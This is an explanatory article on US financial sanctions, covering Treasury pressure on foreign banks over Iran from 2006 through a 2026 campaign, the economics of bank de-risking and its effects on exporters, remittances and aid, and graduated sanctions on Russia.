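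The visiting Treasury officials had no power to order a foreign bank to do anything, so they usually warned of the risk to its reputation. The bankers already knew that their dollars were held in New York, within US jurisdiction. They had also seen the Treasury's 2005 action against Banco Delta Asia, a small Macau bank with North Korean customers, start a run on that bank, and American and Dutch regulators had just fined ABN AMRO $80 million, partly over Iranian payments. Approaching banks directly was also faster than diplomacy, because a bank's board could decide in an afternoon, while EU sanctions needed the agreement of every member state.

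US officials told the *Washington Post* in March 2007 that more than 40 banks had ended or reduced their Iranian business. According to a *New York Times Magazine* profile, Levey had made more than 80 foreign visits and spoken to about 60 banks by late 2008. UBS, Credit Suisse, HSBC, Standard Chartered, Commerzbank and Deutsche Bank were among those that withdrew or cut back.

The number of withdrawals is a loose measure. The count came from the officials running the campaign, and "reduced" could mean that a bank had only stopped taking new customers or handling dollars. Some banks, including the two Swiss banks, had also decided to leave before Levey's team arrived. Prosecutors later found that several of the listed banks had spent years hiding Iranian payments from their American correspondent banks.

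### Steps that made the warnings credible

Between visits, the United States and the UN Security Council took formal action against the banks that Levey was warning about.

| Date | Step | Consequence for a foreign bank |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | OFAC cuts Bank Saderat off from indirect dollar payments, alleging that it carried $50 million to a Hezbollah-controlled organisation | It can no longer clear dollars for Saderat |
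| December 2006 | The Security Council orders a freeze on the assets of people and bodies in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes | Its own government must enforce the freeze |
| January 2007 | OFAC blocks Bank Sepah for financing missile purchases; the Council adds Sepah to its list in March | Dealing with Sepah becomes illegal almost everywhere |
| October 2007 | OFAC blocks Bank Melli, Bank Mellat and Saderat | Iran's largest banks are now on the SDN list |
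| March 2008 | The Council asks states to be vigilant about all Iranian banks, especially Melli and Saderat | Its supervisor starts asking questions |
| November 2008 | OFAC ends the "U-turn" exemption for Iranian banks | It can no longer clear dollars for any Iranian bank in New York, apart from a few exempt purposes |
| July 2010 | Congress threatens the US accounts of foreign banks that serve listed Iranian ones | Even euro business can cost it those accounts |

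The U-turn exemption had kept Iran's oil trade in dollars despite the embargo. Suppose a Japanese refiner owed an Iranian seller $50 million. The refiner's bank sent the money to its correspondent in New York, which passed it to the New York correspondent of a German bank, and the German bank credited an Iranian bank's account in Frankfurt. US rules allowed this because the payment entered the United States from one non-Iranian bank and left for another. After OFAC excluded Saderat from the exemption in 2006, the German bank could still handle these payments for other Iranian banks. After November 2008 it could not handle them for any Iranian bank, and Iranian sellers increasingly had to take euros, yen or yuan.

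The Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010 (CISADA) also covers transactions in those other currencies. It applies to a foreign bank that knowingly handles a "significant" transaction for the Revolutionary Guard, or for an Iranian bank that OFAC has blocked over terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The Treasury can then forbid American banks to hold a correspondent account for the foreign bank, or attach strict conditions to the account. These penalties do not freeze the foreign bank's own money. The Act stated in law what Levey's team had left bankers to infer.

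The Treasury first used the Act in July 2012, against Bank of Kunlun in China and Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq. Elaf cut its Iranian ties and regained access to the US financial system the following year. Kunlun belonged to a Chinese state oil company and needed few dollars, so it kept handling payments between China and Iran despite the penalty. The penalty also gave Iran a banking partner that had no US access left to lose.

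### What happened to Iran's trade, oil revenue and currency

Treasury's visits to foreign banks made trade more expensive for Iran but did not stop it. Importers who had relied on European banks for letters of credit, which guarantee a supplier's payment, had to pay in advance or go through middlemen in Dubai. Oil revenue depended much more on the oil price than on bankers' caution. In 2011, five years after the first visits, it was about $95 billion, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

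The large losses began in 2012, when the United States and the EU targeted the oil trade. A law that President Obama signed on 31 December 2011 exposed foreign banks to US sanctions if they settled oil payments with Iran's central bank, but exempted banks from countries that kept cutting their purchases of Iranian oil. In March 2012 the EU had SWIFT disconnect the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and from July it banned imports of Iranian oil. It had been buying about a fifth of Iran's oil exports. From February 2013 another US law required buyers such as India and South Korea to hold their payments for Iranian oil in local accounts. Iran could spend the money on goods from the country where it was held but could not bring it home.

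Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. Oil revenue dropped to $69 billion in 2012 and kept falling. The rial lost more than half its open-market value in the two years from January 2012. President Ahmadinejad's government caused some of the damage itself by expanding credit and handing out cash in place of subsidies, which fed inflation before the oil sanctions began.

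### How far sanctions produced the nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American officials who had run the sanctions saw the deal as their success, and the sequence of events supports that view. Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president in June 2013 after he campaigned on easing the country's isolation. His government signed an interim deal that November, and during the talks it bargained hard over banking, oil sales and its money stuck abroad.

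Sceptics note that as the pressure grew, Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in 2006 to about 19,000 by late 2013. In their view, Iran responded to sanctions by adding centrifuges to strengthen its bargaining position, and the breakthrough came when Washington dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching altogether. American officials signalled that change in secret talks in Oman in March 2013, before Rouhani's election. Opponents of the deal in Washington argued instead that Obama had eased the pressure just as it was starting to work and could have got better terms by waiting.

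The first two accounts fit together fairly well. Sanctions gave Iran a strong reason to want a deal, and the American concession on enrichment made a deal acceptable to it. Nobody can test the third account, because it concerns sanctions that never happened. Levey's bank visits probably mattered most as preparation, because they pushed Iran into relying on a few banks and currencies that the 2012 measures could then close off. The visits alone are unlikely to have produced the deal, because Iran earned so much from oil in 2011.

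### The return of sanctions in 2018, and INSTEX

President Trump left the nuclear agreement in May 2018, although UN inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. OFAC put Iran's main banks back on its list that autumn, including Mellat on 16 October and Sepah on 5 November, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iran Shadow Banking Facilitators*. This time the United States had no supporting UN resolution. Its European allies opposed the sanctions, and the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. Most large European banks and companies left Iran anyway.

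France, Germany and the United Kingdom tried to build a payment channel that the Treasury could not reach. In January 2019 they registered a company in Paris called INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges. It worked by matching imports with exports:

1. A French company sells medicine to a hospital in Tehran, and a German company buys pistachios from an Iranian exporter for the same amount.
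2. INSTEX arranges for the German importer to pay the French exporter in euros.
3. A sister organisation in Tehran arranges for the hospital to pay the pistachio exporter in rials.

INSTEX was designed to settle trade without moving money across Iran's border or using dollars. But it needed Iranian exports to match against European sales to Iran, and European companies had stopped buying oil, Iran's main export, for fear of American penalties. In May 2019 a senior Treasury official wrote to INSTEX's president, warning that the company and anyone connected with it could lose access to the US financial system. INSTEX completed one transaction, in March 2020, for medical goods worth about €500,000. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, closed it in March 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing it, while Iranian officials blamed the Europeans for giving in to Washington.

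INSTEX could move a payment outside the dollar system, but the companies that used it still depended on that system. A medicine company that sold to Iran through INSTEX, for example, also had American customers and a bank with an account in New York.

Iran's oil exports fell below half a million barrels a day at times in 2019 and 2020, then recovered as Chinese refiners bought discounted oil through small banks and front companies. By the start of 2026 they were back to about 1.5 million. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, puts the oil revenue lost to sanctions since 2018 at nearly $450 billion. Iran broke the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal one after another, and from 2021 it enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. The UN sanctions that the deal had lifted came back in September 2025.

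Iran's income per head fell from roughly $8,000 in 2012 to $5,000 in 2024, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours sanctions. FDD blames mismanagement and corruption as well as sanctions. It also reports that Iran's middle class shrank from 58% of the population in 2011 to 49% in 2019.

### Operation Economic Outcast

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire took effect in April, but peace talks stalled (WNYC, *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched*). The US Navy blockaded Iran's southern ports. On 24 August Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign to stop the rest of the world from handling Iran's money.

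Bessent's campaign resembles Levey's in its basic method. The Treasury said it was meeting banks around the world to warn them about secondary sanctions and to "arm them with the information they need" to shut down Iranian networks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Treasury sanctions Russia's VTB bank, accuses it of Iran deals* (2026). But Levey had made his case in private without stating the threat, while Bessent made his at a press conference. Teams from the Treasury, State and War departments were to give every country a deadline for closing down the Iranian activity the teams had identified. "If they fail to act, Treasury will act," the Treasury said in *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*. Bessent wanted every foreign branch of Bank Melli shut, and in an interview a few days later he spoke of "financial violence if we have to".

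On the first day, OFAC listed nearly 60 people, companies and ships. It also declared that anyone working in five more sectors of Iran's economy (digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping) could face sanctions. A week later, the law firm Debevoise noted in *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) that the rhetoric was sweeping but the new sanctions were limited, and that the campaign relied mainly on threats to Iran's remaining partners.

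The Treasury then made examples of three banks, using a different penalty for each situation.

- **Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank.** On 28 August FinCEN proposed closing the US correspondent accounts of its five branches in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act. It estimated that they had processed $1.8 billion between January 2024 and June 2026 for 103 companies that might belong to Iran's shadow banking networks. The proposal left the bank's operations in Egypt and elsewhere alone, according to U.S. Treasury's *Iran's Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast*.
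- **Golden Global, a small Turkish investment bank.** OFAC blocked it and two subsidiaries in the first half of September. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime's Financial Lifelines in Türkiye* alleges that its founders set it up to bring Iranian oil money from China to Turkey, where money changers turned it into cash and gold. A general licence gave its customers time to wind down their dealings, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported.
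- **VTB, Russia's second-largest bank.** OFAC listed it on 14 September for working in Iran's financial sector. VTB had opened offices in Iran, set up correspondent accounts with sanctioned Iranian banks and built a system for settling trade in rials and roubles, according to Wendel (2026), in *US hits major Russian bank VTB with Iran-linked sanctions*.

The VTB listing had little effect on VTB itself, which OFAC had already blocked in February 2022 and sanctioned again in January 2025 because of Russia. Like Kunlun in 2012, VTB had already lost the dollar business that the Treasury could threaten. The listing was a warning to banks in countries such as China, India or Turkey that still dealt with VTB. They could now lose their own US accounts over Iran as well if they carried out a significant transaction with it.

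*Treasury Marks 100 Days of 'Operation Economic Outcast'* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the Treasury counted more than 280 new targets by the hundredth day. The Treasury had listed over 1,700 Iran-related targets since February 2025, and the average rose from about 77 a month before the campaign to about 85 a month during it. The bigger change was in how other governments treated Iranian banks. Türkiye took control of Golden Global and revoked Bank Mellat's licence in September. Lebanon revoked Bank Saderat's in October, 19 years after OFAC listed the bank for moving money to Hezbollah there. The UAE restricted Bank Melli's branches, and Bank Sepah's British arm collapsed in November.

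### Separating the sanctions from the blockade

Bessent credited the operation with halting Iran's oil trade and driving its currency to a record low. But the blockade caused most of the halt in oil trade and probably much of the currency's fall.

Iran's oil exports had collapsed before the operation began. According to Rudaw, they fell 93% after the war started, from 1.5 million barrels a day to 102,000. Axios' *5 ways Iran's economy is wilting under Trump's pressure* (2026) quotes William Jackson of the consultancy Capital Economics, who wrote on the day Bessent launched the campaign that the blockade had already cut Iran's "financial lifeline". By then Iran was living on taxes, other exports and oil money from before the war. U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran's Oil Sector* says that Iran has loaded no oil onto ships since 25 August,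 but it mentions the military blockade in the same sentence. Sanctions listings do not take effect so completely overnight, especially against buyers who had ignored sanctions for years.

The currency figures have a similar problem. The rial fell to about 3 million to the dollar in late November, having lost over 60% of its value in less than a year. That period includes the war, the blockade and several months before either, while the operation covers only about the last hundred days. Inflation was already above 80% in the week the operation began, according to Fortune (2026), and the International Monetary Fund had forecast in April that the economy would shrink by 6.1% in 2026.

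| Change | When it happened | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Oil exports down 93% | After 28 February, before the operation | War and blockade |
| No oil loaded onto ships | From 25 August | Blockade |
| Cost of shipping a container up from $3,000 to $12,000 | After the blockade began | Blockade |
| Rial down over 60% | Over most of a year | War, blockade and sanctions together |
| Iranian banks lose licences in Türkiye and Lebanon | September and October | US financial pressure |
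| Iranians abroad lose a US licence for sending money to relatives | From 8 September | US sanctions, directly |

The bank closures are the best evidence that the financial campaign had an effect separate from the military one, because naval forces off Iran's coast could not revoke a banking licence in Beirut. It is less clear how much the closures hurt Iran, since its banks abroad had been under sanctions for most of two decades and the Treasury has not published how much money was still passing through these branches. Some governments also had their own disputes with Iran during the war. The Week's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) reported that the UAE was already halting trade at the time of the launch, while observers expected China and Russia to resist and thought the land routes through Pakistan and Turkey would be hard to police.

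The sanctions and the blockade also reinforce each other. In *Trump's Operation Economic Outcast at 100 days* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera), the economist Mohammad Farzanegan calls the blockade central to the damage because it deprives Iran of the foreign currency it needs for imports. With little new money coming in, Iran depends more on savings and trade revenue held abroad, which the bank closures and crypto freezes make harder to use. The Treasury says it has worked to freeze hundreds of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency linked to the Iranian government.

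Much of the harm falls on ordinary Iranians. In WNYC's *Can Trump's economic war against Iran do what airstrikes and negotiations couldn't?*, one woman told NPR that a modest basket of groceries cost her about $30, when the minimum wage is roughly $100 a month. The blockade and earlier inflation probably account for most of that hardship, but OFAC chose to suspend the licences for family remittances, academic exchanges and sport. Debevoise observed that none of these had given the government meaningful support, and that US pressure now also fell on academics, athletes and families who relied on money from relatives.

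Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in November that the economic pressure was devastating enough to make further major US combat operations unnecessary. Iran's leaders admitted the hardship but remained defiant. At the start of December, a hundred days into the campaign, they had not accepted American terms.

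## Why banks go further than sanctions require

Many of the banks that left Iran also stopped handling payments for food and medicine, which US sanctions allow. Lawyers use the term over-compliance for refusing business that the law permits in order to avoid risk or cost. De-risking is broader, because the bank closes the accounts of a whole class of customers, such as money-transfer firms, instead of judging each one.

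### The bank's calculation

A bank can lose money on a perfectly honest customer, because it has to pay for checks and carries the risk of a fine. It does better to drop the customer if:

expected profit < screening cost + (chance of a violation × penalty)

Expected profit here means what the bank earns before these two costs, and the penalty includes legal bills. The yearly figures below are invented.

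| | Small charity working in Syria | Large exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | $3,000 | $900,000 |
| Screening cost | $8,000 | $150,000 |
| Chance of a violation × penalty | 1 in 2,000 × $10 million = $5,000 | 1 in 200 × $50 million = $250,000 |
| Result for the bank | Loses $10,000 | Gains $500,000 |

The bank closes the charity's account and keeps the exporter's, even though the exporter is ten times as likely to cause a violation and the penalty would be five times as large.

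Clearer rules may not be enough to make the bank keep the charity as a customer. If new guidance halved both the screening cost and the chance of a violation, the bank would still lose $3,500 a year. Even if the government promised never to fine the bank, it would lose $5,000 a year if it still had to check the charity's partners in Syria. The formula also leaves out the compliance officer's own incentives. An officer who approves the charity gains nothing if all goes well and takes the blame if it doesn't. Because liability is strict, the bank can be fined even if the officer checks carefully.

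Bankers describe their decisions in much the same way. In a GAO survey covering 2014 to 2016, 40 of the 86 banks that served money-transfer firms had closed at least one such account for reasons related to money laundering. Banks commonly explained that the customer had not supplied enough information or that compliance costs made the account unprofitable. In its 2021 review, the U.S. Treasury warned that small American firms might also turn down legal business to avoid the cost of complying with sanctions.

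### Easy to tighten, hard to relax

This calculation greatly extends the Treasury's reach. OFAC has a few hundred staff, while a large international bank can employ thousands of people to check customers and payments. One well-publicised penalty can change decisions at all such banks. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) reports that after BNP Paribas was fined $8.9 billion in June 2014 for violating US sanctions, banks reassessed the cost of compliance and cut back their correspondent networks.

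The same officials have much less influence when they want banks to return. In May 2016, four months after the nuclear deal with Iran took effect, Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London and encouraged them to take on legal Iranian business. Stuart Levey, who had once toured the world urging banks to leave Iran, was by then HSBC's chief legal officer. He replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that HSBC had no intention of taking on such business, and pointed out that Washington was asking foreign banks to do what it still forbade American ones to do.

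Kerry could tell the bankers what the law was at the time, but he could not tell them what a prosecutor or the next president would do. The United States restored its sanctions two years later, so the cautious banks had judged the risk correctly.

Every bank along a payment's route must also accept it. If aid payments pass through four banks, and each bank accepts nine in ten of the payments that reach it, about a third will fail (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). Even if officials persuade the charity's own bank to send the money, a correspondent bank that the charity has never dealt with may reject it.

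### How many relationships have banks cut?

The best count of correspondent banks comes from SWIFT's payment messages. CPMI (2023), a committee of central banks, reports that between 2011 and 2022 the number of active correspondents abroad fell by 19% for North America, 34% for Africa and 47% for Latin America and the Caribbean. The series ended with the 2022 data.

Countries seldom lost access altogether. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) found that the value of payments kept rising and that most places remained reachable through longer chains of banks. But many small banks now depend on very few correspondents. In a survey of about 300 banks by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial regulators, 45% relied on two or fewer correspondents for over three-quarters of the value of their foreign payments. The FSB also found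 37 banks that had dropped some of their charity clients and five that had dropped most of theirs.

In an earlier survey, the World Bank (2015) received replies from 91 national banking authorities, 20 large international banks and 170 local ones. Just over half the authorities and three-quarters of the large banks reported a decline in correspondent relationships. These shares probably exaggerate the problem, because the World Bank chose many of the respondents after hearing that they were having difficulties. IFC (2017), the World Bank's private-sector arm, surveyed banks separately and found that 27% reported a decline, including 35% of those in sub-Saharan Africa.

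### Sanctions, money-laundering rules or low profits?

Sanctions are only one reason countries lose correspondent banks, and probably not the main one worldwide. Rice and von Peter compared how many correspondents each country lost between 2012 and 2018 with its growth, trade, corruption and legal status. The loss was about 20 percentage points larger in countries that international standard-setters repeatedly named as high-risk for money laundering. Years under US sanctions made no such difference. Congo and South Sudan gained correspondents while under sanctions. Syria, Yemen and North Korea lost them, but they were also on the money-laundering list, so the two causes are hard to separate.

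This test could miss much of the effect of sanctions. It counts a programme aimed at a few warlords the same as a near-total embargo. It also measures losses only in the sanctioned countries, but a large sanctions fine can make a bank more cautious everywhere.

Bankers' explanations are also hard to separate. In the FSB's survey, about 40% of banks cited a change of business strategy, a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, and 22% cited compliance or reputation. Borchert and colleagues surveyed 91 local banks that depended on foreign correspondents, across 28 countries. Of those banks, 37% said there was too little business to justify the cost of checks, 32% blamed stricter enforcement of money-laundering rules, and only 3% cited lower customer demand. Low profit and high compliance costs amount to one explanation, since a small account can be worth keeping until the checks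 become expensive.

The cause of de-risking is clearer in some cases. GAO estimated that about 80% of banks near the US border with Mexico limited or refused accounts for customers at high risk of money laundering because those customers attracted more scrutiny under the Bank Secrecy Act. Sanctions are a likelier cause in Armenia and Central Asia, where banks cannot easily cut their ties to Russia. In GTR's *The new iron curtain*, an official of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development said de-risking had hit Armenian banks hard in the previous two years.

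### Effects on exporters

Borchert and colleagues studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey from 2011 to 2020. They asked local banks when they had lost foreign correspondent banks, and mapped the local banks' branches. Using a sample of 23,751 firms, they then compared exporters in towns where a branch's bank had lost a correspondent with similar firms in towns where this had not yet happened.

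| Outcome in affected towns, compared with similar firms elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of exporting, in the year of the loss | 3.8 percentage points lower |
| Likelihood of exporting, four years later | 35.2 percentage points lower |
| Export revenue, two years later | 53% lower |
| Employees, four years later | 12% fewer |

Firms replaced only part of the lost exports with sales at home. In a revised version of the paper, forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues add that some firms closed.

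These are very large effects for the loss of a single banking relationship somewhere in town. One of the two statistical methods showed small differences between the groups even before the loss, so the match was imperfect, but the results were similar when the researchers linked each firm to its own main bank. The study measures the harm from losing correspondents for any reason, so it does not show how much sanctions contributed. A World Bank study of eight emerging economies, cited by Rice and von Peter, found only limited damage to whole economies, because local banks managed with fewer and sometimes more expensive correspondents.

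### Effects on remittances and aid

GAO's *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018) draws on interviews with 12 firms that send migrants' money from the United States to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal or Somalia. All 12 had lost bank accounts, directly or through their agents, in the previous ten years. Two of the four Somali firms had lost every corporate account. Nine of the 12 had turned to channels such as cash couriers. One Haitian firm's monthly cost of moving money to its main account had risen from about $15,000 to $90,000.

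Treasury officials told GAO they saw no sign that remittances were falling, and migrants said they could still send money. Most of the firms had absorbed the extra cost. But the Treasury could not check whether remittances had fallen, because its data did not separate them from other cash leaving the country. Rules meant to expose terrorist finance had also shifted some legitimate money from bank transfers to couriered cash, which is harder to trace.

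Aid groups face similar obstacles. In another 2018 review, GAO looked at 18 American-funded aid projects in high-risk countries including Syria. The organisations running seven of them had run into banking problems such as delayed or refused transfers, though only one of the seven said the problems had harmed its work. Fifteen of the 18 organisations had faced such problems somewhere in the world in the previous five years.

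Over-compliance kept medical supplies from patients in Iran. After US sanctions returned in 2018, a Swedish manufacturer stopped supplying special dressings for people with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin blister at a touch, even though the dressings were exempt. Human Rights Watch, which described the case in 2019, found that exemptions had failed to overcome the reluctance of banks and companies.

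Afghanistan is the most extreme case. According to CPMI, the number of its correspondents abroad fell by 66% between 2011 and 2022, and payment messages fell by 93%. After the Taliban took power in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves. In February 2022 OFAC licensed nearly all dealings with the country's governing institutions, but many foreign banks stayed away. The UN had to fly in banknotes to pay for its work, and had brought in about $2.9 billion by early 2024. War, the loss of foreign aid and the collapse of Afghanistan's own banks also explain part of the isolation, so the licence alone could not have ended it.

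### Remedies

Governments have mostly tried to make aid payments legally safer. On 9 December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian payments and supplies from the asset freezes in UN sanctions programmes. The exemption covers UN agencies, charities that take part in UN aid plans, and their partners. It initially applied to the sanctions on al-Qaeda and Islamic State for only two years, but the Council removed that time limit in December 2024. Within two weeks of the original vote, OFAC added general licences to many of its own programmes, covering charities, international organisations and sales of food and medicine.

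These exemptions removed a real obstacle for aid groups, which had previously needed separate permission for some programmes. But they don't require a bank to make any payment. The bank must still confirm that a transfer qualifies, which costs money, and it earns no more from the charity than before.

A comfort letter assures a bank that the government will not penalise a particular transaction. In 2020, Switzerland opened a channel to sell food and medicine to Iran. Exporters disclosed their Iranian customers in detail, and the Treasury gave the Swiss bank involved written assurances. The first payment was for €2.3 million of cancer and transplant drugs. But officials have to examine each arrangement, so comfort letters can't reassure nearly as many banks as a fine deters. A letter to one bank may also not reassure the others in the payment chain.

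In April 2023 the Treasury published a de-risking strategy that Congress had required. It focused on small money-transfer firms, charities working in dangerous places and foreign banks with little correspondent business, and identified profitability as the main reason banks dropped them. It proposed more consistent bank examinations and longer notice before closures. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) found the recommendations more useful than the diagnosis. The law firm Davis Polk complained that the strategy offered nothing new and played down the government's part in making banks cautious. That complaint is fair, because fines and examinations affect which accounts are profitable.

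Account closures became a partisan issue in 2025. On 7 August President Trump ordered regulators to stop criticising banks over damage to their reputations, and to look for banks that had closed accounts over customers' politics, religion or lawful business. Unlike the earlier remedies, the order makes it riskier for a bank to refuse a customer. But it does little for the charity in the example, because a bank may still close an account that is unprofitable or poses a sanctions risk. The Treasury's 2026 campaign against Iran also gave banks good reason to stay cautious about foreign business.

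If nearly every bank refuses the same customers, the government may have to share the risk, as Just Security argues about Somali-American money-transfer firms. Federal agencies told GAO that they opposed immunity for banks serving such firms because it could weaken efforts against money laundering and terrorist finance. Subsidizing screening would avoid that problem, since the government could still fine a bank for carelessness. In the invented example, a subsidy of $10,000 a year would let the bank break even on the charity, and subsidizing a thousand such accounts would cost $10 million a year.

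## Graduated financial sanctions on Russia, 2014 to 2026

When Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in early 2014, the Treasury had spent eight years pushing Iran's banks out of world finance. Pushing out Russia's banks would have done far more damage to other countries. *Lessons from Russia for the Future of Sanctions* (Harrell 2015) puts Russia's annual output at $2.1 trillion, twice the combined output of every other country under US economic sanctions. Russia exported 7.2 million barrels of oil a day and supplied about a third of Europe's natural gas. Its trade with the EU was worth €369 billion a year. Its largest bank, Sberbank, held more assets than Bank of New York Mellon, and American officials feared that blocking a bank that large could set off another financial crisis.

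The Obama administration began in March 2014 with ordinary asset freezes on Russian officials, Crimean separatists, four rich associates of President Putin, and Bank Rossiya, a small bank that Kremlin insiders controlled. On 20 March Obama signed Executive Order 13662, which let the Treasury sanction whole sectors of the Russian economy. For nearly four months the administration used the order only as a threat, while officials worked out how to apply it. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew later said they were looking for "asymmetries", areas where Russia relied on Western money or technology but where restrictions would do little harm elsewhere (Lew, in *Remarks of Secretary Lew on the Evolution of Sanctions*).

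### Sanctions on new debt

US officials found a weakness in Russian corporate borrowing. The Russian government had modest debts and large reserves, but Russian banks and energy companies borrowed heavily in Europe and the United States. By one estimate Harrell cites, Russian companies would need about $120 billion of foreign finance in 2015 just to replace maturing loans. Without it, they would have to cut spending or ask the government for help. The pressure would build as each loan matured, so markets would have time to adjust.

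OFAC turned this idea into directives, each with its own list of companies:

| Directive | Companies | Prohibited for Americans from 2014 | Later tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Banks | New shares, and new debt longer than 90 days (16 July) | 30 days from 12 September 2014; 14 days from 28 November 2017 |
| 2 | Energy | New debt longer than 90 days (16 July) | 60 days from 28 November 2017 |
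| 3 | Defence | New debt longer than 30 days (12 September) | None |
| 4 | Energy | Goods, technology and non-financial services for deepwater, Arctic offshore and shale oil projects in Russia (12 September) | Similar new projects anywhere in the world from 29 January 2018, if a listed company owns at least 33% or has most of the votes |

Treasury imposed the September 2014 round after Russia had sent hundreds of tanks and other weapons into eastern Ukraine, and extended the first directive to Sberbank. The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA), which Congress passed after Russia interfered in the 2016 US election, required the 2017 changes.

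Suppose an American bank had lent money to a Russian bank in 2012, with repayment due in October 2014. The American bank could accept the repayment, but it could not extend the loan by a year, because OFAC treated such an extension as new debt. It could lend the money for 30 days, collect it and lend it again, as long as the contract did not oblige it to keep lending. It could also keep the Russian bank's correspondent account open and clear its dollar payments, as OFAC's *Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions* explains.

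The fourth directive worked even more slowly, because it cut off equipment and expertise only for the difficult oil fields that Russia would need later, as its existing ones declined.

These sanctions were harder for banks to apply than a blocking order. Screening software matches names, but an employee may have to read the contract to find out how long a loan runs. Harrell reports that OFAC underestimated this problem and that banks built expensive, labour-intensive systems to deal with it.

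### Who paid for the sanctions

The best-known study of the effects on companies is *The Sword and the Shield* (2017), by Ahn and Ludema, two economists who worked at the State Department. They matched the US and EU lists to a database of company accounts and found 545 companies that were sanctioned or associated with sanctioned people, and 2,392 subsidiaries. They then compared changes in these firms between 2012 and 2016 with changes in about 78,000 others. Because they compared firms in the same country, narrow industry and year, a fall in the oil price that hurt all Russian oil producers equally would not count as an effect of sanctions.

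On average, a sanctioned company lost about a quarter of its revenue, half its assets and a third of its employees relative to its peers. Companies in which a sanctioned firm held only a minority stake lost nearly as much, although the sanctions did not legally apply to them. Ahn and Ludema suggest that trading partners could not tell which subsidiaries the sanctions covered and avoided them all.

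The averages conceal a large difference between ordinary companies and those the Russian government particularly valued. Ahn and Ludema combined three official Russian lists of firms important to defence, the economy or the financial system. Of the 374 firms on them, 40 were under sanctions. Converted from the study's logarithms into percentages, the estimates are:

| Change relative to similar firms | Ordinary sanctioned firm | Sanctioned firm on a Russian official list |
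|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −27% | −1% |
| Assets | −51% | −32% |
| Employees | −35% | −20% |

The likely reason is that the Russian government compensated its favourites. A month after the United States listed Bank Rossiya, the Russian government gave the bank the sole contract to service the $36 billion domestic electricity market. The state bank VTB asked for $5.4 billion in new capital. Ahn and Ludema point out that such help shifts the cost of sanctions from the company to the state, which may suit the country imposing them. They estimate the cost to the Russian government at $13 billion or more.

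Keerati, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, found in *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions* that the sanctions hurt other Russian companies more than the sanctioned ones. She confirmed that sanctioned companies almost completely stopped borrowing abroad. But they then borrowed at home, which raised Russian interest rates, and Russian banks preferred to lend to these large, well-connected customers. Smaller companies that had never borrowed abroad could not get credit. As a result, sanctioned companies shrank by 29% less than other Russian companies.

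Keerati says the two studies differ because Ahn and Ludema included foreign companies in their comparison. That can't be the whole explanation, since Ahn and Ludema's method already compared firms within the same country. The disagreement matters because sanctions that squeeze small businesses and strengthen state companies do nearly the opposite of what Lew wanted. The University of Florida's *Sanctions on Russia's businesses haven't worked* (2023) describes other research that found only modest, temporary losses, as companies rearranged their subsidiaries, changed suppliers or got help from the state.

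### Separating sanctions from the oil price

Russia's economy shrank by 3.7% in 2015, according to the first official figures. The price of oil, its main export, had more than halved since the previous summer, and most studies that Ahn and Ludema review conclude that oil did much more damage than sanctions. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2015 that sanctions might reduce output by 1% to 1.5%. Russia's later recovery supports the IMF's view. It began when oil prices rose in 2016, although the sanctions stayed in place and some became tighter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions on Russia*.

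Adding up losses company by company gives less stable estimates. Ahn and Ludema's 2017 version put the total at 1.4% of Russian output, close to the IMF's figure. Ahn (2022), in *The Sword and the Shield*, put it at 4.2%, or 7.5% including the cost of protecting favoured firms. The estimated effect on an average company had barely changed, so the difference must come mainly from how the researchers scaled it up. Ahn calls the 4.2% a naive extrapolation. It also assumes that business lost by sanctioned companies did not go to their competitors.

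### Rusal, a company too connected to block

On 6 April 2018 the Treasury tried full blocking sanctions on a very large Russian company, Rusal, which made about 7% of the world's aluminium. It also listed Rusal's parent company, EN+, and the businessman Oleg Deripaska. Foreigners who kept dealing with Rusal risked secondary sanctions, so European and Asian customers also began looking for other suppliers. The London Metal Exchange stopped accepting newly made Rusal metal.

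The price of aluminium rose 37% within two weeks, from $1,977 a tonne to $2,718, according to The National's *Sanctions on Russia put aluminium supplies on fast track to collapse*. Rusal also owned Aughinish, an Irish refinery that made alumina, the powder that smelters turn into aluminium. If Aughinish closed, smelters elsewhere in Europe might have to close too. European governments complained to Washington.

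The Treasury retreated on 23 April, 17 days after the listing. It gave customers several more months to end their dealings with Rusal and said it would lift the sanctions if Deripaska gave up control. It then extended the deadline repeatedly while the two sides negotiated.

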